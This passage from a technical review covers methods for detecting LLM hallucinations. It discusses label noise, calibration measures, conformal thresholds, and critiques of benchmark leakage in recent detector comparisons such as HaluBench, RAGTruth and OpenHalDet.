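| Quantile of unlabelled scores | The gate by Kingetsu and colleagues | The score is higher than 80% of those on some sample prompts, if the program converts it to a rank |

Each of these targets can differ from the truth. For example, if a catalogue omits a fork that is in the picture, a detector that has learned the catalogue perfectly will score the correct word "fork" as high risk.

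Agreement is the least direct of the five, because a model can repeat an error. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and drew three more answers to each. One model made nine errors, and in four of them all the extra answers supported the wrong answer. The other made eight errors, and the same happened in two. The counts are small, but they suggest that a substantial share of errors are unanimous.

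A better probe can't fully solve this problem. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) gives a bound on the error rate of a detector that estimates agreement:

$$\Pr(\text{wrong verdict}) \le e_\alpha + B\,\mathbb{E}\,|\tilde\alpha - \alpha|$$

Here $\alpha$ is the true agreement, $\tilde\alpha$ is its estimate, and $B$ depends on how many answers lie close to the threshold. The term $e_\alpha$ is the error rate of the best possible threshold on the true agreement. A perfect estimate removes the second term, but if $e_\alpha$ is 0.2, the bound still allows 20% of verdicts to be wrong. A particular detector might do better by using other information, but the theory does not guarantee it.

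### How often the labels are wrong

Judge models are much cheaper than human annotators, so many detectors learn from their verdicts. Besides HaluNet's own judge, whose labels matched human ones 94% of the time, Tong and colleagues tried an independent judge, which matched them on 91.9% of the same 284 answers. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that chance gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1, was 0.880 for the first judge and 0.836 for the second. (The paper also reports only 71.7% agreement between the two judges on all 300 answers. This must be a misprint, because judges that match the human labels so often have to match each other on at least 81%.)

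An agreement of 94% means about 17 wrong labels, and their effect depends on which way the judge erred. The judge labelled about half of the answers in that sample as hallucinated. If all 17 mistakes were correct answers that the judge rejected, about 12% of the hallucination labels would be wrong. If all 17 were hallucinations that the judge accepted, about 12% of the "supported" labels would be wrong, which could be much worse on datasets where the judge finds few hallucinations. On SQuAD questions with passages, it labelled only 8.6% of Qwen3-14B's answers as hallucinated. If 12% of the "supported" labels there were also wrong, the judge would have missed more hallucinations than it found.

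OpenHalDet labels answers using GPT-4o-mini, which compares each one with a list of acceptable answers and, where available, known wrong ones. Li and colleagues describe the labels as consistent and scalable, but not as a final human judgment of factuality. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested the same model as a detector on HaluEval, where it caught 67% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 7% of the correct ones. It should do better in OpenHalDet because it sees reference answers, but how much better is unclear.

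Similarity labels can be wrong even for simple answers. Sharma and colleagues count an answer as correct if its average ROUGE-L score is at least 0.7 or its score on BLEURT, a learned similarity measure, is above 0.5. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Like the word-overlap F1 in Token-Guard's tests, it can be high for a false answer that differs from the reference by only one word. The false answer "It opened in 1899" scores 0.75 against the reference "It opened in 1889", so the rule labels it correct.

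Sharma and colleagues compared their labels with those from another version of the rule, which uses the highest ROUGE-L score instead of the average. The two versions gave the same label to more than 99% of 148,270 answers. But both would accept "It opened in 1899", so their agreement is not evidence that the labels are correct.

In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) trained the same kind of probe on several targets. Probes trained to predict how often the model's answers were wrong reached an average AUROC of 0.79 on SQuAD and 0.74 on Natural Questions. Probes trained to predict how far the answers were from the reference in meaning reached only 0.55 to 0.62 on SQuAD and 0.56 to 0.59 on Natural Questions. They explain that a wrong answer can be close to the reference and a correct paraphrase far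 from it. The comparison somewhat favours the first target, because the test labels seem to come from the same correctness check as that target.

That check also depends on wording, since it accepts an answer that contains the reference answer or passes two similarity thresholds. The reference answer may be wrong too. Meyer and colleagues found errors in the benchmark when they audited their trivia results.

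### From a score to a probability

A developer can turn a raw score into a probability with labelled answers that the probe did not see in training. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to them:

$$p = \sigma(a s + b)$$

Here $s$ is the raw score, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted parameters. Isotonic regression instead fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. Suppose three equally large groups of answers have scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and hallucination rates of 10%, 40% and 30%. The rate falls between the last two groups, so isotonic regression merges them and gives both a risk of 35%.

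The usual measure of the result is expected calibration error, or ECE. The program sorts answers into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{average score}_b - \text{error rate}_b\,\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total.

For example, in a set of ten answers, five have a score of 0.9, and three of those are hallucinated. The other five have a score of 0.2, and one of those is hallucinated. The score is 0.3 above the hallucination rate in the first bin and equal to it in the second, so the ECE is $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.15$. Platt scaling with $a = 2.56$ and $b = -1.90$ maps 0.9 to 0.60 and leaves 0.2 unchanged, which reduces the ECE on these ten answers to zero. The ECE may be higher on other answers, so it has to be tested on data that wasn't used to fit $a$ and $b$.

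A score with a low ECE can still be useless for telling hallucinated answers from correct ones. A detector that gave all ten answers a score of 0.4 would have an ECE of zero, because four of the ten are hallucinated. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for the confidence that models state in words. For the smallest Gemma 3 model on science questions, Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 0.687 to 0.030, but the stated confidence of models of that size had an AUROC near 0.5, which is hardly better than guessing which answers were wrong.

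The Brier score is the average squared difference between each answer's score and its outcome, which is 1 for a hallucination and 0 for a correct answer. It reflects both calibration and how well the scores separate hallucinations from correct answers. In the example, it is 0.245 for the raw scores, 0.24 for a constant score of 0.4, and 0.20 after Platt scaling. The raw scores rank the answers better than a constant does, but their overconfidence raises the Brier score by more than the better ranking lowers it.

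*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends ECE as a remedy for high-confidence errors, which entropy cannot detect. ECE can show that a system makes many such errors but not which answers are wrong, because it is calculated over a whole set of answers.

Detectors can rank very differently by ECE and by AUROC. In *HalluScan* (2026), the detector with the lowest ECE, 0.083 after a correction to its scores, ranked fourth of six by AUROC. The detector that ranked second by AUROC had an ECE of 0.372. Most of its scores were between 0.05 and 0.20, which would mean a 5 to 20% chance of hallucination if read as probabilities, but 39 to 69% of the answers in that range were hallucinated.

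### Measured calibration of hidden-state scores

Few studies of hidden-state scores report calibration, but Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) do in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They took 500 medical exam questions, paired each with one right and one wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the pairs in four styles, from textbook prose to internet slang. They then fed these ready-made answers to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and used a logistic probe on one hidden state to predict whether each answer was correct.

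The probes ranked the answers fairly well, but their average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.341, far above the 0.05 that Mishra and colleagues cite as the usual limit for good calibration. A constant score of 0.5 would have had an ECE of zero, because half of the answers were correct. The probes' ECE was probably so high because a probe with thousands of weights can separate 800 training examples almost perfectly, which pushes its scores towards 0 and 1 even where it is often wrong. Platt scaling reduced the ECE to 0.135, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.234.

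The test was too small to show whether Platt scaling had worked properly. Only 100 answers were left for fitting the curves and another 100 for the final measurement. If 100 answers are spread evenly over ten bins, even perfectly calibrated scores will have an ECE of about 0.10 by chance, so much of the remaining 0.135 could be noise. The small sample probably also explains why isotonic regression did worse, because its step function has many more values to fit than the logistic curve has parameters.

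With more suitable data, the order can reverse. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025), a general machine-learning comparison, reports an ECE of 0.157 for raw scores, 0.039 after Platt scaling and 0.032 after isotonic regression. But the largest error in any single bin rose from 0.36 to 0.46 with Platt scaling and 0.48 with isotonic regression. A low average error can hide a large error among the highest scores, which matters to a user who acts only on those.

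Isotonic regression can also limit the choice of threshold by merging distinct confidence levels. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral*, it reduced them from an average of 20.2 to 5.3, and to one in the worst cases. Platt scaling kept them all. If its slope is positive, it also leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares two hidden-state probes with confidence measures based on the model's output. After Platt scaling, the expected calibration error was 0.072 for a linear probe and 0.039 for a small neural network, against 0.016 to 0.037 for the output-based measures. The linear probe still had the best Brier score, which suggests that it separated right from wrong answers better than the other measures did, despite its poorer calibration. It might therefore be the better choice for ranking answers, but perhaps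 not for estimating the probability that an answer is correct.

All of these figures also depend on the share of test answers that are hallucinated. Suppose a score of 0.8 is correct on a set where half of the answers are hallucinated, so an answer with that score has 4 to 1 odds of being hallucinated. If only 5% of answers are hallucinated in actual use, and nothing else changes, the odds shrink by a factor of 19, and the same score means a risk of about 17%. The correction is simple if the new rate is known, but finding that rate requires labels from the new setting.

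### Predicting how often the model will be wrong

A label based on one answer can misrepresent the risk. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.3 and spreads the other 0.7 over many wrong answers. Greedy decoding picks the right one, so the question gets the label "correct", even though a sampled answer would be wrong 70% of the time.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev replace this label with a "soft target", the share of ten sampled answers that are wrong:

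$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} Z_j, \qquad N = 10$$

where $Z_j$ is 1 if answer $j$ is wrong and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.8 then has an unusually clear meaning: about eight in ten of the model's answers to this question would be wrong. They prove that the estimate is right on average and that no other unbiased estimate varies less. It is still rough with ten answers. For a true risk of 0.5, the typical error is about 0.16.

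The proof assumes the checker makes no mistakes. If the checker mislabels 6% of both right and wrong answers, a question the model always gets right has an average target of 0.06. The risk also depends on the sampling temperature. Miftakhova and Zaytsev sample at a temperature of 1, whereas a program that always picks the most probable token will be either always right or always wrong on a given question.

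The probe reads the prompt's hidden states before the model writes anything, and learns how much weight to give each token. The baseline is the linear probe, which uses a plain average over the tokens. The table shows AUROCs averaged over five models.

| Questions | Linear probe, one label | Weighted probe, one label | Weighted probe, soft target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.629 | 0.749 | 0.780 |
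| Natural Questions | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.729 |
| HotpotQA | 0.577 | 0.622 | 0.650 |

The soft target adds two or three points, less than the learned weighting does. It raised the AUROC for every model on SQuAD and Natural Questions. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, the results with and without it are identical to two decimals for two of the five models. Separately trained probes would be unlikely to match so closely, so those figures may contain a copying error. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the soft target sharply lowered the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.744 to 0.570.

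The method is meant to estimate a risk, but Miftakhova and Zaytsev report only how well it ranks questions. They could have tested calibration with the data they already had, by grouping questions by predicted risk and comparing the predictions in each group with the share of sampled answers that were wrong. Until someone does this, we don't know whether a prediction of 0.8 means that about 80% of sampled answers will be wrong.

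### What a model learns about its own accuracy

Even a score trained on correctness may track something else when the questions change. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They added small trainable matrices to each model and a linear probe on its final hidden state. The training target was the probability that the original model gave to the correct option, so they needed no judge or repeated sampling.

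Before training, the confidence that the models stated in words had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics held out from training. Part of the improvement may come from reading a probe instead of a written number.

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with a second quantity, consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on one option:

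$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

$H$ is the entropy over the $M$ options. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the consistency is 0.88. The accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. Consistency is therefore a good guide to accuracy except when the model is confidently wrong.

For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlations with the trained prediction were:

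| Test questions | With accuracy | With consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exams (MedMCQA) | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, the prediction followed consistency more closely than accuracy, even though it was trained to predict accuracy. It greatly overestimated accuracy on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. It also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four options, though the true accuracy often did.

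The two sets differ in how close the test questions are to the training questions. The held-out medical topics, such as ophthalmology, are separate subjects from the training topics. The held-out arithmetic questions are multiplications by a one-digit number, and the training set includes harder multiplications as well as easy additions and subtractions. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the predictions followed consistency instead.

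The farther a test question was from its 100 nearest training questions, the closer the prediction was to consistency rather than accuracy. Distance accounts for only about a quarter of the variation (the correlation is 0.49). Another factor may be that the difficulty of an arithmetic question is visible in its digits, which makes the model's accuracy easier to learn from examples than in medicine.

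Consistency appeared early in training and accuracy later. When Yax and colleagues moved the probe to the middle of the model, it still tracked consistency but mostly stopped tracking accuracy. The consistency signal is therefore not just a copy of the output probabilities, which the model computes from its last layer.

These correlations don't measure calibration, since adding 0.2 to every prediction would leave them unchanged. The models were also fairly small and answered without written reasoning. But the experiment gives a concrete reason to distrust a calibration result from one subject when applying it to another, because on unfamiliar questions a predicted accuracy of 0.8 may mostly mean that the model strongly favours one answer.

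### Thresholds with a guarantee

Some users want a threshold that catches, say, 95% of hallucinations, rather than a probability for each answer. Conformal prediction provides one without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) emphasises that the guarantee holds for a finite number of examples, not just in the limit of infinite data.

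The procedure for hallucinations sorts the risk scores of $n$ known hallucinations from lowest to highest and uses one of the lowest as the threshold. For example, if there are 19 known hallucinations and the user accepts missing 10%, the threshold is the second-lowest score. A new hallucination from the same population is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions in the order. It is missed only if it falls in one of the two positions below the threshold, so the chance of missing it is 2 in 20, or 10%.

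The threshold is the $k$-th lowest score, where $k$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down and $\alpha$ is the acceptable share of misses. Sinha's printed formula rounds up instead, which allows slightly more misses than $\alpha$. With $n = 600$ examples and $\alpha = 0.05$, it allows 5.2%.

Sinha's experiments show how little the guarantee can be worth. The risk score combines distances between sentence embeddings, which are vectors for whole texts, with an entailment model and a token-level similarity check. It does not use the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, but it shares Token-Guard's reliance on similarity. With a target of 95%, the results were:

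| Test set | Hallucinations caught | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio, biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | 94.5% | 100% |

The detection rate is always close to the target. But a program could meet that target by flagging a random 95% of all answers, and the results on RAGTruth and HaluEval are about that bad. Lowering the target to 80% on HaluEval still left 90% of correct answers flagged. The guarantee controls only misses, so meeting it with a poor score produces many false alarms. Swapped answers are easy to catch because they are about something else.

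The procedure can instead limit false alarms. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) uses examples without hallucinations and flags an answer if its scores are unusually high compared with those of the examples. If the scores are poor indicators of hallucination, the procedure misses more hallucinations.

Both guarantees require exchangeability, which means that the new case and the earlier examples were equally likely to have come in any order. A new subject, a new version of the model, or using the score to steer generation can break this. For example, if a program redraws an answer until one passes the threshold, every hallucination that reaches the user will have passed it, regardless of the guarantee for first drafts.

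The guarantee also holds only on average across all hallucinations. If 90% of hallucinations are wrong names and 10% are wrong numbers, a detector that catches all the wrong names but only half the wrong numbers still catches 95% overall. It will catch a much smaller share for a user who asks mostly about numbers. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) proposes a way to adjust the threshold when the mix of cases changes.

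*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its thresholds on held-out data but does not claim a conformal guarantee, because new data may differ from the held-out data. The same caution applies to most thresholds for hallucination scores.

### How many flags are right

A detection rate and a false-alarm rate still do not answer the question a reader has when a span lights up, which is how likely that span is to be unsupported. Suppose that 5% of spans are unsupported, and that a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Among 1,000 spans, 50 are unsupported and 950 are supported. The detector raises 40 justified flags and 95 false ones, so the share of flags that are right is

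$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.80}{0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.10} = \frac{40}{135} \approx 30\%$$

Flags look much more reliable on the many test sets where a third or more of the answers are hallucinated.

Longer answers are more likely to contain a false alarm. At a 10% false-alarm rate, an answer with 20 supported spans has an 88% chance of at least one false alarm if the detector's errors are independent. For 80% of flags to be correct when 5% of spans are unsupported, the detector would have to cut that rate to about 1% while still catching 80% of the unsupported spans.

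## Scores retested without clues in the test data

A detector can do well on a test for reasons unrelated to truth or support. For example, if people wrote the correct answers in a test set and a chatbot wrote the wrong ones, a detector only has to recognise the chatbot's style. Two large comparisons from 2026 tested the scores under stricter conditions. Hussain and Kantarcioglu published theirs in May, and Li and colleagues (not the group that built HaluEval) released OpenHalDet in June. Their results mostly agree on which detectors are strongest but differ sharply on RAGTruth.

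### The charge against four datasets

Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B and a few of them on eleven other models. They divide their six datasets into two groups, teacher-forced and live-generated. The teacher-forced datasets are HaluEval, TruthfulQA, MedHallu (medical questions) and Legal (questions about court cases). They argue that the prompt in these datasets contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer, so a detector can find the label in the text. They write that the model answers freely in the live-generated datasets, RAGTruth and HaluBench.

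"Teacher-forced" normally means that the model reads a ready-made answer instead of writing its own, which need not reveal the label. HaluEval stores a right and a wrong answer to each question, but users normally show the model one at a time. *aiXamine* (2025), a safety test suite that includes HaluEval, describes each prompt as containing either factual or hallucinated content. *MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) also pairs each question with one candidate answer. The leak that Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe may therefore come from how they built their prompts.

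Ready-made answers can contain clues even when the model is given only one of them. Ravi and colleagues quote a wrong answer from HaluEval: "750 7th Avenue and 101 Park Avenue are located in Albany, New York." The correct answers in this part of HaluEval come from an older question set, HotpotQA, and are usually a name or a short phrase, such as "New York City". A detector could therefore do well by flagging every full sentence. Li and colleagues, who built HaluEval, had ChatGPT select the most plausible of the wrong answers, but this does not make them match the correct answers in form.

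Alvi and colleagues' version of TriviaQA has an even clearer clue. Its correct answers are the dataset's reference answers, and its hallucinations are wrong answers written by a small model, Gemma-2-2B. A detector could get a perfect score just by distinguishing reference answers from Gemma's writing. Their detector reached an AUROC of 0.98, but the test cannot show how much of that comes from detecting errors.

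### A control that may use the answer key

To measure such clues, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a control called TXTEMB that has no access to the model. It counts the words in the hallucinated answer and in the reference answer, gives rarer words more weight, and takes the cosine between the two sets of weighted counts. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on Legal, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. If a detector's AUROC is less than 0.05 above the control's, they treat the result as a likely product of surface wording.

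The printed formula can't produce these results, because it gives the same number for a question whether the tested answer is right or wrong. The program may instead compare the tested answer with the reference, but then it uses the answer key. For example, if all words have equal weight, the false answer "It opened in 1899" has a cosine of 0.75 with the reference "It opened in 1889", and the correct answer has a cosine of 1. The control would rank the two correctly, although nothing in the wording of the false answer shows that it is false. A detector that sees only the tested answer can't make this comparison.

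Even that interpretation does not explain all the results, because if it were correct, the AUROC on TruthfulQA would also be near 1. The score of 0.98 is therefore weak evidence that other detectors succeeded by using surface clues. A classifier trained only on the text of the answers, without a reference to compare them with, would be a better control.

Another experiment supports this criticism more directly. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu had the model write its own answers to the HaluEval questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Using new answers removed any clues but also changed the errors and the labels, and the model's own errors may be harder to detect. Still, the drop is large, and a detector in use would have to catch the model's own errors.

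### The results on Llama-3.3-70B

The table gives the AUROCs for ten of the detectors. HaMI learns which tokens to rely on, and PRISM adds a prompt about truthfulness before it reads the hidden states. "Activation variance" is a probe on how much the hidden states vary across ten answers. MIND trains a classifier on automatically generated labels, and SelfCheckGPT checks whether repeated answers contradict the one being tested.

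| Detector | Truth labels in training | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | yes | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT | yes | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| HaMI | yes | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Activation variance | yes | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| PRISM | yes | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| MIND | no | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| HaloScope | no | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
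| Semantic entropy probe | no | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| EigenScore | no | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SelfCheckGPT | no | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| TXTEMB (control) | | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | not applicable |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that SAPLMA and DRIFT are the only reliable detectors and that most label-free methods perform near chance. They also conclude that no method works on RAGTruth, where all scores fall between 0.43 and 0.57.

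The table only partly supports the first conclusion. SAPLMA and DRIFT are the best on HaluBench, and the result holds for other models. Across all twelve, DRIFT ranged from 0.77 to 0.92 and SAPLMA from 0.79 to 0.94. But HaMI, PRISM and activation variance also did well on HaluBench. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT is only 0.04 above the control, which is less than the margin Hussain and Kantarcioglu require.

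The second conclusion is too strong for HaluBench. With 250 hallucinated and 250 correct answers, a random score would fall between about 0.45 and 0.55 in 95% of tests. Three of the label-free methods reached 0.67, which is a weak signal but better than chance. HalluShift, which measures how much the hidden state changes direction between two layers, got 0.31, so reversing its score would have given 0.69.

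The third conclusion contradicts the table. Activation variance has an AUROC of 0.78 on RAGTruth and PRISM has 0.39, both outside the stated range. The paper does not explain either figure. If the 0.78 is correct, at least one method worked.

The results also suggest that the prompts do not reveal the answers. If they did, supervised probes should have learned to use those clues on all four datasets. But SAPLMA is near chance on HaluEval, and both SAPLMA and DRIFT score between 0.48 and 0.57 on MedHallu and Legal.

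### Who wrote the HaluBench answers

HaluBench provides the best evidence for SAPLMA and DRIFT, but none of the twelve tested models wrote any of its answers. The models processed existing text, as in an ordinary teacher-forced test. Ravi and colleagues assembled HaluBench from HaluEval, RAGTruth and four datasets in which GPT-4o altered some of the correct answers, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe its answers as freely generated and labelled by an automated judge.

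About 10,000 of HaluBench's 15,000 items come from HaluEval, the dataset whose results Hussain and Kantarcioglu disregard. If they drew their 500 HaluBench items at random, about two thirds came from HaluEval. Any difference in style between right and wrong answers in HaluEval would then also appear in most of the HaluBench test.

Three of their own results suggest that the probes rely on such a difference. The control reached 0.77 on HaluBench, although the paper puts it at about 0.50 on live-generated data. When they trained DRIFT on one dataset and tested it on another, the best score was 0.725, from training on HaluEval and testing on HaluBench, and the next best was 0.60. On HaluBench, the best detector did about as well with 20 training examples as with 400. Twenty examples are rarely enough to learn a subtle distinction from thousands of numbers, but they could be enough to learn that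 wrong answers tend to be full sentences.

The score of 0.91 may therefore overstate how well these probes detect errors in a model's own writing. Much of the score may still reflect real error detection, because the GPT-4o alterations keep the style of the original answer and are harder to spot by format. Separate results for each source within HaluBench would help settle this, but the paper doesn't include them.

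### Other weaknesses of the comparison

Hussain and Kantarcioglu simplified several rival methods, including SAPLMA, HaloScope and MIND. Their version of MIND takes its labels from a threshold on entropy. Their account of another method, ACT, is hard to reconcile with its results. They describe it as a logistic regression on joined hidden states, which would also fit their own DRIFT-concat, yet ACT scored 0.62 on HaluBench and DRIFT-concat scored 0.91. They also classify ACT as label-free in one part of the paper and as needing labels in another.

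The agreement methods may not have had a fair test either. EigenScore and SelfCheckGPT need ten answers that can differ. According to the reproducibility appendix, all text generation used a temperature of 0, at which a model gives essentially the same answer every time. The main text mentions random sampling, so the appendix may be wrong. If it is right, these methods had no differences to measure, which would explain why EigenScore got exactly 0.50 on four of the six datasets.

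Some tables contradict each other. DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu is 0.55 in the main table, 0.89 in the table that verifies high scores, and 0.40 in the table on transfer between datasets. On HaluEval, a method that trains on deliberately corrupted answers has an AUROC of 0.54 in one table and 0.97 in another. Differences this large can't come from rounding or a different random split.

The samples are also small. Five of the datasets have about 500 items each, and the paper describes holding out 20%, which leaves about 100 for testing. With 100 answers, an AUROC of 0.915 should have a 95% interval of about ±0.06. The reported interval for DRIFT on HaluBench is 0.889 to 0.938, which is as narrow as a test on all 500 answers would give. This is harmless if Hussain and Kantarcioglu combined the held-out scores from cross-validation, but the AUROC is too high if they included answers used in training.

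Hussain and Kantarcioglu stored the models' weights in 4 bits to save memory, but this probably matters less. AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16 when Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally fitted a probe at one numerical precision and used it at another, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu used the same precision for both steps. Their probes also did well on HaluBench with the same 4-bit models.

### RAGTruth is not beyond reach

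Other researchers got far better results on RAGTruth. Rathmayr and colleagues trained a logistic probe on 15,090 of its responses and tested it on 2,700 others. In *SIRIN*, a toolkit for comparing detectors, Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-4B's hidden states as it read the responses. They also tested judges, models that read the source and the response and give a verdict. The table shows AUROCs for each of RAGTruth's three tasks.

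| Detector | Question answering | Summaries | Data-to-text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathmayr and colleagues' probes, four models | 0.86 to 0.87 | 0.77 to 0.84 | 0.86 to 0.88 |
| Parchiev and colleagues' best probe for each task | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| ModernBERT trained as a judge | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as a judge, no training | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-4B trained as a judge | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

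Rathmayr and colleagues' probes reached 0.879 to 0.894 with all tasks combined. The researchers list earlier results by other groups of 0.803 for SAPLMA, 0.809 for a semantic entropy probe and 0.857 for LUMINA, a method that measures how much a response draws on the source. The earlier tests used responses from one model at a time, so the figures are not directly comparable. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) converts each hidden state into a longer list of features, most of them zero, and reports AUROCs above 0.80 for Llama-2-7B and 13B.

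A detector can also work by reading only the text. On the same 2,700 responses, Rathmayr and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.864 for LettuceDetect, a classifier trained to mark unsupported spans. Averaging its score with that of their best probe raised the AUROC to 0.924. MiniCheck, a general fact-checking model, scored only 0.663. Asking the four probed models whether any part of the response was unsupported gave AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.73.

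These figures need some caution because RAGTruth also contains clues: hallucination rates differ between its tasks. HaluBench includes 900 RAGTruth items, almost certainly the question-answering third of the test set, and only 18% of them are hallucinated. The rate for the full test set is 34.9%, which implies about 43% for the other two tasks. A detector that recognised only whether a response came from the question-answering task would reach an AUROC of about 0.63 on the full set. The results for separate tasks avoid this problem.

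Length is another clue. Response length alone has an AUROC of 0.71 on question answering, but is no better than guessing on summaries and data-to-text. A probe might also raise its score by recognising which model wrote a response, since GPT-4 hallucinated in 9.3% of its responses and weaker models in more than half of theirs. Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes without responses from one of the six models and tested them on that model's responses, which lowered the AUROC by only about 0.02. The probes had therefore not just memorised each model's style, although detecting roughly how capable a model is could still help in a test that pools responses from several models.

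The clues make Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results on RAGTruth more puzzling, because a supervised probe on a mixture of tasks should at least have been able to learn the difference between them. With 100 test answers, a useless detector would usually score between 0.38 and 0.62, and almost all their detectors did. Chance variation can't explain why a method that reaches 0.80 or more elsewhere scores 0.47 here.

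The smaller training set partly explains the difference. It had 400 responses, while Rathmayr and colleagues had 15,090 and also compressed each hidden state to 512 numbers to prevent overfitting. Without compression, their AUROC was 0.09 to 0.20 higher on training data than on test data. With it, the gap was about 0.01. Overfitting of this size would lower a probe's test score, but not to the level of chance.

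Mismatched labels are a more likely cause. Human annotators labeled the original RAGTruth responses, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that the model they tested produced its own responses. If they generated new responses with Llama-3.3-70B but kept the old labels, the labels would not describe the text that the detectors scored. A probe could still have used the differences between tasks, unless their sample came mostly from one task. The paper has too little detail to identify the fault, but on balance the evidence is against its claim that hidden states fail on RAGTruth.

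### OpenHalDet and the effect of access

Li and colleagues' OpenHalDet is a cleaner test because the tested model writes its own answers to questions from 17 datasets, so correct and hallucinated answers come from the same model. They compared 16 detectors on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and ran some further tests on a 70B model. All the detectors scored the same answers, and those that need repeated answers used the same five samples.

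Li and colleagues excluded answers that their judge, GPT-4o-mini, labelled as abstentions. OpenHalDet's datasets cover programming, mathematics and tool use as well as question answering, so a "hallucination" can be a failed program or a wrong tool call, as well as a false or unsupported statement.

The detectors fall into three groups by the access they need. The first uses only text, including repeated answers and the confidence a model states in words. The second also uses token probabilities, and the third uses hidden states or other internal values. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four models. The first three columns of figures are group averages, and the last two are for the strongest hidden-state detectors.

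| Task | Text | Probabilities | Internal values | SAPLMA | MIND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (8 datasets) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| RAGTruth | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Scientific reasoning | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Programming | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
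| Tool use | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Li and colleagues conclude that more access to the model raises the best achievable performance but does not guarantee an improvement. The group averages barely differ, and on Llama-3.2-3B the internal group has the lowest overall average, at 0.659, compared with 0.661 for text and 0.665 for probabilities. Within the internal group on that model, MIND averages 0.75 and CCS averages 0.57. CCS looks for a direction in the hidden states that separates statements from their opposites.

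A group's average depends heavily on which methods are in the group, so the best detector for each task is more informative. A detector that uses internal values is the best in 25 of the 32 combinations of task and model. Its lead is often small, and a detector that uses probabilities is the best on mathematics for both Qwen models. The internal group also has the most members, which gives it more chances to include the best detector.

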